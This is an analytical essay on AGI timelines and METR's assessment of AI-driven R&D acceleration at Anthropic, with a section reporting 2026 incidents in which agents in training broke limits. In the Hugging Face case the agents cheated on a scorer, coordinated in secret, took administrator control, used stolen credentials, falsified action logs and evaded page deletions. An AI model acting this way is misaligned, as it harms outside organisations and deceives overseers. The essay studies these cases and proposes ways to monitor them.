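Other forecasters had similar experiences. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible if training improved very quickly. Models didn't reach it, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. In January 2026 a METR researcher forecast the year's AI progress in software engineering. A month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

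AI 2027 has been unusually accurate for such an aggressive scenario. In February 2026, its authors judged that events had moved at about two-thirds of the pace they had described, according to Observer. Todd cites a later update of 70% to 90%. Revenue is at least one area where the scenario was too slow. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, thezvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up METR had found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario.

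This record is a good reason to distrust people who dismiss short timelines as hype. It is weaker evidence about AGI itself, because nearly all of these forecasts concerned benchmarks or revenue, which are easy to score and are the areas where AI has done best. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Someone who underestimated progress in mathematics may be equally wrong about work that requires judgement, but the scores so far don't show that.

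### What would favour an early or late date

Measurements at the end of 2027 should help show how fast the time horizon is growing. If it keeps doubling every four months from Astra's 40 hours, agents would by then succeed half the time on tasks of about 540 hours, or three months of full-time work. At the older seven-month rate, the figure would be about 180 hours, or one month. To tell the difference, METR would need enough tasks this long and a way to exclude runs in which the agent cheated.

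Progress on judgement would be better evidence on whether AGI will arrive by 2030 than another high score in mathematics. If METR's researchers started to use tests that models had designed, or if agents improved as quickly at choosing research directions as at writing code, the main argument for a late date would be much weaker. A year of strong coding results with no progress on tasks that require judgement would support that argument.

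The price of computing power is a less obvious clue. Renting a chip normally gets about 30% cheaper each year, but Todd found in spring 2026 that the price had risen by 30% in four months. He reasons that if a chip could do the work of a white-collar employee, companies would bid its price up from about $2 an hour towards $50. A shortage of chips could also raise prices, so a rise would be convincing evidence only if supply were also growing quickly. Slowing revenue would make AGI by 2030 look less likely, because developers would struggle to pay for larger training runs. So would slower growth in computing power before 2028, unless better algorithms made up for it.

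AI systems may be less likely to pass a test of reliability on real work by accident than any other test. If the rough five-month doubling rate in OpenAI's figures continues, the company's agents should complete well over half of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks by the end of 2027. If the agents still fail most of those tasks at that point, AGI by 2030 would look unlikely under any definition that requires AI to do whole jobs.

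## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Most projections that put AGI near 2030 assume that AI will keep improving at a steady rate. If AI systems already do much of the work of improving AI, that rate could keep rising, and AGI would then arrive before the date projected from past trends.

Christiano's feedback loop can start long before AI does research alone. Even if a model only helps people write code and run experiments, the next model arrives sooner and can help more. Progress could therefore speed up a great deal with human researchers still in charge. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because the report's argument did not account for this possibility.

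### When a feedback loop runs away

The two brakes that Christiano named, harder discoveries and scarce computing power, could make each advance take longer than the last, even with better AI helping. A toy model shows how much depends on the balance. Suppose that a step is a fixed gain in capability, that the first step takes 12 months, and that each later one takes f times as long as the one before it. The first n steps then take

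12 × (1 − f^n) / (1 − f) months

unless f is exactly 1, in which case they take 12n months.

| f | First five steps | All steps, however many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 months | 24 months |
| 0.7 | 33 months | 40 months |
| 0.9 | 49 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 60 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 89 months | No limit |

At f = 0.7 the steps take 12 months, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and so on, and their total never exceeds 40 months, however many there are. At f = 1 progress is steady, and above 1 it slows down. The exact value matters too, not just whether it is above or below 1. At 0.9 the loop also runs away, but the first five steps take about four years.

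No real developer could take infinitely many steps, because each training run takes some minimum time and the company would eventually run short of some resource. So f would have to rise at some point, though capabilities might have advanced very far by then. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a fuller economic model for METR in July, including whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

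### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how the loop works in practice comes from one company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

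thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw. It included benchmark scores for internal models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, training compute in each field, headcount, spending on AI agents, and counts of the code that teams had written. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data that it considered too sensitive.

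METR's main public result is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's plainer statement that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the unpublished evidence. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which covers noise in the scores but not the chance that the index measures the wrong thing.

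Three unreleased models strongly influenced METR's estimate. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. The company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The internal scores make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace, a reading that thezvi argues is possible from the released models alone.

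METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic did use more computing power, but it had also been adding it before October 2025. 80,000 Hours says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted so long.

METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The published support is fairly thin. Some researchers said AI had sped up their area a lot, one of them because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The timing fits too, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided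 for hours. But many other things were changing at Anthropic in late 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role then.

METR also considered whether the loop might stop because Anthropic ran short of algorithmic improvements, data, or computing power for training or experiments. It saw no evidence that any of these bottlenecks would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in this conclusion. The list of bottlenecks came from a few months' study of a process that Anthropic's own researchers find hard to interpret, so it may omit one that matters.

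Anthropic mostly agrees with METR's findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He said AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised a separate analysis by the company.

METR was more critical of what Anthropic told the public in August, when the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR got 1.97 from the private figures, according to 80,000 Hours. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the August document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July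 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said it has reached that threshold.

### Doubts about the doubling

The AECI consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so scores could start rising twice as fast while performance on messier work improved more slowly. METR gives this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

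Another possibility is that Anthropic started from an unusually low rate. Its models improved more slowly between 2023 and 2025 than they did later, so part of the change could be a return to normal. 80,000 Hours notes that the speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with Anthropic's own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

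OpenAI's figures give some support to the catching-up explanation. Since August 2025, its internal version of the capability index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's trend for the best models. The ratio is rough because the two indexes may contain different benchmarks. Still, OpenAI also uses its own agents for research, and its index doesn't appear to show a doubling in the pace of progress.

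Reasoning models are another possible explanation that does not involve AI doing research. Epoch AI found that they brought a one-time jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first ones appeared in 2024, well before Anthropic's scores began to rise faster, so they could explain the change only if Anthropic was slow to get the full benefit.

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most precise objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a jump in ability that does not recur every few months. When he allows for such a jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. Shlegeris is right, and METR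 says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But outsiders cannot see that evidence, so those who find Ord's reading of the public scores convincing have no reason to change their minds unless they trust METR.

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version still gave a figure near two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran a check using public data, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but it convinced him. Neither check resolves the objection about messy tasks, because both rely on the same kind of benchmark.

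A doubling on the index might also underestimate the change in what models can do. 80,000 Hours reports METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores have been rising hardly any faster than before, even though AI has begun to settle problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

The assessment changed the minds of people who had studied the question closely. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and regards the assessment as strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

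### How a 12-fold gain can produce a doubling

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal Slack polls, people who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The two figures can both be right, because AI does not speed up every part of research. If a share s of the work goes k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed is

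1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

A 12-month project might consist of six months of work that AI can help with and six months of other activities, such as waiting for experiments to finish and agreeing on priorities. If AI makes the work it can help with 12 times as fast, those six months shrink to two weeks, but the other six remain. The whole project then takes 6.5 months, which is 1.85 times as fast.

Even an infinite gain on half the work would give no more than a doubling. If the staff's reports are accurate, the rise from a sixfold gain with Mythos 5 to a 12-fold gain would have raised total speed only from 1.71 to 1.85. Extending AI's help to more of the work has a much larger effect:

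| Share of work that AI speeds up 12-fold | Total speed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.85 |
| 75% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 5.7 |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar figure by a different method. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. She starts from the fact that better algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute.

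The industry-wide estimate that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from computing power and threefold from algorithms, illustrates her argument. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, so effective compute must grow 144-fold in a year. If computing power still grows fourfold, algorithms must supply the remaining 36-fold, which would take about 3.3 years at the old rate. Algorithmic progress therefore has to run about 3.3 times as fast to double progress overall. Cotra's own estimate is a little lower, at two to three times.

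Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and have diminishing returns, with the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of each (a Cobb-Douglas function). Doubling the pace with the same computing power for experiments therefore takes four times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and Anthropic has been using them up faster than before. Cotra therefore thinks that labour may now need to be about 10 times as productive to maintain the doubled pace.

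She points out that this would be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because 10 people rarely get 10 times as much done as one. It would be like giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day. An earlier METR note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, made a much weaker claim.

Cotra says that her 10 "lines up surprisingly well" with the staff's 12, but she also says that substantially more or less is plausible, so the match is less impressive than it looks. METR considers the Slack polls behind the staff's number very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In its review of the February risk report, METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and criticised the company for counting a missing answer as a no.

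Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier survey, asking what the question was and how long respondents spent answering it. A person who says "12 times" may mean that one task took a twelfth of the time, or that they finished 12 times as many tasks, including some they wouldn't have bothered with before.

People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes an early 2025 METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR allowed AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers afterwards estimated that the tools had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with them. The models were far weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to whether AI now helps Anthropic's researchers,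 but it is a good reason to measure the effect instead of relying on opinions.

The formula and Cotra's model give similar results for the present but different ones for what happens next. Suppose the gain to researchers doubles again, from 12-fold to 24-fold. Under the formula, if AI can help with only half the work, the total speedup rises by about 4%, from 1.85-fold to 1.92-fold. In Cotra's model, researchers find better algorithms about 40% faster. The two differ on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. A researcher with plenty of time to think might choose experiments so well that far fewer are needed, but some questions about a very large model can't be answered until someone trains one.

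### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra claims that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. As 80,000 Hours describes it, Anthropic used to take two years to make a certain amount of progress and has now made that much in one. It might make the same amount again in six months, then three months, then six weeks.

In the toy model, this corresponds to *f* = 0.5, and the remaining steps take 12 months in total. That total is very sensitive to how much progress has already accelerated. If progress is now *a* times as fast as it was, and each new step is *a* times as fast as the one before, the later steps take 24 / (*a*(*a* − 1)) months in total.

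| Acceleration so far | Next step | All later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, the low end of the plausible range | 14 months | About 5 years |
| 1.4, with Ord's adjustment | 12 months | About 3.5 years |
| 1.9, the benchmark estimate | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2, the overall judgement | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3, the high end of the plausible range | Under 3 months | 4 months |

METR's published evidence is compatible with anything from a few months to several years, even if the acceleration compounds. But the acceleration may not compound. The extrapolation assumes that a change seen once will repeat indefinitely, and some of that change had nothing to do with AI. The scores fit a line that becomes steeper in October 2025 and then stays at about the same slope, which is what a single lasting increase in speed would look like.

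Cotra's partial answer is that discoveries keep getting harder, so AI's contribution has to grow just to hold progress at its new rate. A straight line at the steeper slope therefore suggests that the contribution has been growing all year, but not that it will grow fast enough to make the line steeper again. METR sees a significant risk that it will, and 80,000 Hours reports that it cannot rule out much faster progress within six months.

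How much AI speeds up its own development depends largely on how soon it can do research without help, because the work people still do limits the pace. Claude did some of Anthropic's research work from end to end this year, with humans supervising, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. A model that rates other models' work may be too generous in deciding which contributions count as leading.

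Even if the 26% is accurate, it cannot account for a doubling in speed. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, total speed would rise only to 1.33 times what it was. The remaining gain has to come from AI helping people with work they still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that assistance accounts for most of the gain, but that there are some signs that autonomous work will play a larger role soon. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

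In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those Claude already does. Companies probably automate the easiest tasks first, so progress from 26% to 100% could be much slower than the rise from 1% to 26%.

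OpenAI makes a comparable claim about its own models. In *Research acceleration*, it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, while people set the priorities. Yet OpenAI estimates that its agents still fail about two-thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which suggests they need a lot of supervision. OpenAI hopes to have an AI system that can advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028, which would be a much larger achievement.

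Naam's finding that the reliability of OpenAI's agents has improved only slowly directly challenges the idea of a runaway loop. If AI were speeding up all of AI research, one might expect the reliability of research agents to improve early. But Naam's argument concerns what OpenAI's agents can do on their own, while most of Anthropic's reported gain came from people and AI working together. An assistant that fails often can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot.

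The two rejected papers that reassured Narayanan show where people are still needed. In that experiment, by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did all the engineering, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Agents that can do the engineering but cannot tell which results are worth having would speed up that part of research and leave the rest to people. However, the agents used older models than Anthropic's staff had by October, so agents may since have become better at judging results.

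### What would settle the matter

Anthropic's progress over the next year offers the simplest test. If its pace stays at double the old rate, the company would take until October 2027 to make another two years' worth of progress as measured at the old rate. If the acceleration compounds, as in the naive extrapolation, it would get there by April 2027. At Ord's figure of 1.4 times the old rate, without compounding, it would take until about March 2028. These dates are far enough apart to distinguish even with noisy scores, but outsiders would need results for unreleased models, because those results raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

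Measuring how much of the change AI causes is harder. Anthropic could run a larger version of METR's 2025 experiment by giving its latest model to a random half of its research teams and comparing how long each half took to reach results that others could verify. The company would lose some research time, which may be why no developer has published such a trial of its newest models. Withholding only the newest model would slow research less than withholding AI altogether. It would also measure more directly how much each generation of AI speeds up research, which is what the loop depends on.

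Similar access to a second company would help METR test the catching-up explanation. OpenAI and Google also have strong models and good reason to use them in research. If METR found that their progress had doubled for the same reason, it would be hard to attribute Anthropic's result to a slow start. If their progress had barely changed, Anthropic's might well return to its rivals' pace once it had caught up.

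Researchers could also test whether experiments set a hard limit on how much AI can speed up progress. If Anthropic's staff report a 24-fold gain next spring and the company's progress has not sped up, either the reports are worthless or the work that AI cannot help with has become the bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues' repeats of the paper-writing experiment should help show which explanation is right. If experts began to accept papers from agents working alone, AI would have started to take over choosing and judging research as well as the engineering. The half of the work that now keeps the overall speedup below twofold would then no longer take a fixed amount of time.

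## Whether advanced systems stay within their instructions

Faster AI research is useful only if the systems doing it stay within their instructions. Tests of ability cannot establish whether they do. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes an agent in training that, on 8 May 2026, had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not download. It tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded. The first agent was already misbehaving, and its attempt was harmless only because it lacked the ability to succeed.

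### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The instructions allowed no other method. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and many of those are probably impossible.

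METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, using login credentials they found online and flaws in the company's software. They ran commands on its live systems and copied four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and cooperative and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public already used.

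The agents were looking for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each flag, so METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two explanations overlap. When METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents got the flags, so they could have received full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

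Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it. Ethical objections occasionally had an effect, though the hacking continued. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

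METR's findings are less certain than its precise figures make them seem. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A full investigation would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which the July investigation did not cover.

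OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a security alert from 27 June to agents using an improvised message board, but decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed the shared service, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff replaced the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

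Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating agents' activity inside its own network, OpenAI first found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It told the public on 21 July.

### Other incidents in 2026

The other incidents differ in how much the agents had to do to get out. In some, people had left a way open by mistake.

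| Type | What happened | When | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured tests | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Unrequested actions on live systems | OpenAI agents used a German wiki to store information and coordinate | June | September |
| Unrequested actions on live systems | An OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |
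| Government sites | OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September |

*OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure that its models breached three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) adds that a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had found a fourth case of unauthorised access by September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) reports further unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during security tests.

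In the wiki case, which did less damage, the site's administrator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, and one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI classed the case as misalignment, not as a security incident like the July attack.

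The Associated Press reported the probing of US government sites in September. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, also cites incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a public library of code. According to Inc. Russia, California claims that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, some of which exposed employees' personal data. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says every major developer faces such risks.

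### Systems escaping control, or badly isolated tests

These incidents could show AI systems starting to escape human control, or capable tools pursuing their assigned goals in poorly isolated tests.

A manager at the security firm Forescout argues for the second reading in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. If a test has an unintended way out, a persistent agent may find it regardless of its instructions. This fits the cases in which developers told models they were in a simulation but left a connection to the real internet open. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated is mistaken about where it is, which is different from ignoring a limit.

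The July evidence supports this reading in part. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the cheating. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate. When it later gave agents the instructions and harness that its customers' agents use, their tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold in preliminary tests. But a 100-fold cut in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that the others used.

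Other evidence supports the first reading. Agents also cheated on tasks unrelated to hacking, which suggested to Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research that the problem might have a deeper cause, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). Training appears to have reinforced the cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the July model.

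Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how to cheat, and 66 of the 100 that METR classified showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An interest in resources beyond the task makes it somewhat more plausible that future agents would treat people as obstacles, as Christiano fears. But most of the agents that gave up their chance of passing seem to have concluded that they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose.

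The best evidence that the agents were not trying to escape human control is that they mostly tried to deceive automated systems rather than people. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small tests. In every case METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents also tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

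Poor isolation let the agents get out, and they tried partly because their tasks were impossible. They carried on after noting that Hugging Face was off limits because their training had rewarded cheating, which better isolation would not fix. The July agents are therefore best understood as systems that pursued a score with little regard for the limits on how to get it. This is a failure of alignment, but it falls well short of a plan to take control from people.

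### How developers judge alignment

Developers have three main ways to find out whether a model will stay within its instructions. They can watch what it does, read the reasoning it writes out, or examine the computation inside it.

In a behavioural test, researchers give a model opportunities to misbehave and count how often it does. OpenAI's hundredfold figure comes from such a test, which the company built after the attack. The method yields clear numbers, but only for situations that somebody thought to test. Before May, for example, OpenAI had little reason to test whether agents would build a message board inside a service for downloading software. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

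A model's written reasoning can reveal why it acted as it did. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs and found that the July models were often explicit about trying to deceive the grader. But written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

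Examining a model's internals could in principle avoid this problem. For example, researchers look for patterns of activity that accompany deception, regardless of what the model writes. But before they can rely on a pattern, they have to establish what it means, usually by comparing it with the model's behaviour. OpenAI's published explanation of the July attack is based on what the agents wrote and did.

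The published evidence on recent models gives only limited reassurance. On 19 July, agents running on a relative of Astra with different final training used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's network. The problem therefore extended beyond the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It also extended beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic's disclosures involve Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal model.

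### What a behaviour monitor should count

Published totals of incidents are almost impossible to compare. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. All three figures could be right, because people can count the same event in different ways. For example, the Hugging Face attack was one break-in, but it involved about 700 agents, and Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions.

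Even with a common definition of an incident, raw counts are of little use without a measure of how much work the agents did. Suppose one company has 80 incidents in 10 million hours of agent work and another has 20 in one million hours. The first has 8 incidents per million hours and the second has 20, so the company with fewer incidents has the higher rate. Likewise, if a company's incidents double while its agents do four times as much work, its rate halves. A count can also rise because a company has started looking harder for incidents, and the company that looks least may report the fewest.

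**Unauthorised actions per unit of use** should therefore come first. Hours of agent work are a better unit than the number of tasks, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Companies should report separate rates for training, testing, internal use and customers' use, since the safeguards differ so much. Outsiders cannot calculate even the July rate, because OpenAI redacted some of the details and METR could say only that at least tens of thousands of agents ran. The share that joined the message board would be 6% if 20,000 agents ran, and about 1.3% if 90,000 did.

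Monitoring needs a separate scale for severity, from a blocked attempt, through access to an outside system, to lasting damage or the theft of personal data. A single rate can hide a rise in serious incidents. In one of the training runs behind the July model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

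**Time to detection** depends on which event it is measured from and what counts as detection. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face nine days after they first got into its systems, but ten weeks after the first message on an improvised board. The alert on 27 June came before the break-in, yet the staff who saw it let the test continue. In the 20 September escape, the shutdown was slow despite a quick alert. A monitor should therefore record when the first alert came, when somebody understood it and when the activity stopped. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July break-in, though it designed that monitoring after learning what to look for.

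Monitors should measure **time to disclosure** both from the event and from when the developer learned of it. OpenAI announced its role in the July attack a day after discovering it. The wiki activity became public almost three months after it happened, and the earliest of Anthropic's three cases took at least as long. A long delay may mean that a company kept quiet or that it had not noticed, and monitors can't tell which without knowing when it found out. How a company classifies an event may also affect disclosure, since OpenAI did not treat the wiki case as a security incident. It has since said it is developing a new reporting framework.

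**Recurrence after a fix** is the best test of whether a company has dealt with the cause. OpenAI brought a repaired version of the shared service online early on 6 July, and within 48 hours agents had reached the public internet again through a different flaw. The 20 September escape used yet another route, and it came after the much larger security overhaul that followed the attack. A company that counts only repeats of the same technical fault can record each of these repairs as a success. The monitor should count every return of the behaviour, by whatever route, and compare its rate before and after the fix over similar amounts of use.

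## Whether AI systems could cause mass harm

The damage an agent does when it ignores its limits depends on what it can do and what it can reach. The July attack on Hugging Face ended with some stolen code. A more capable agent, or a person using one, might shut down hospitals or help start an epidemic.

### From a test result to real harm

Several conditions have to hold before an ability seen in a test hurts large numbers of people:

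1. **Ability.** The model can do the harmful task, or enough of it to make a difference.
2. **Access.** An attacker gets a version of the model that will not refuse, by tricking it, stealing it or downloading it.
3. **Intent or misbehaviour.** A person wants to cause harm, or the AI system does so unprompted.
4. **Other resources.** The attacker has what the model cannot supply, such as a laboratory.
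5. **Weak defences.** Nobody prevents the harm or contains it in time.

Evaluators mostly measure ability. A dangerous ability may do little damage if one of the other conditions is not met, but the conditions are not independent. For example, a model that is good at hacking could steal money to pay for other resources. And if the model itself misbehaves, no attacker needs to gain access to it. OpenAI's agents were already running inside the company in July, so safeguards on customers' accounts would not have stopped them.

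### Cyber attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an agent to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

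A later version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on the computers that run industrial machinery. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

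| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

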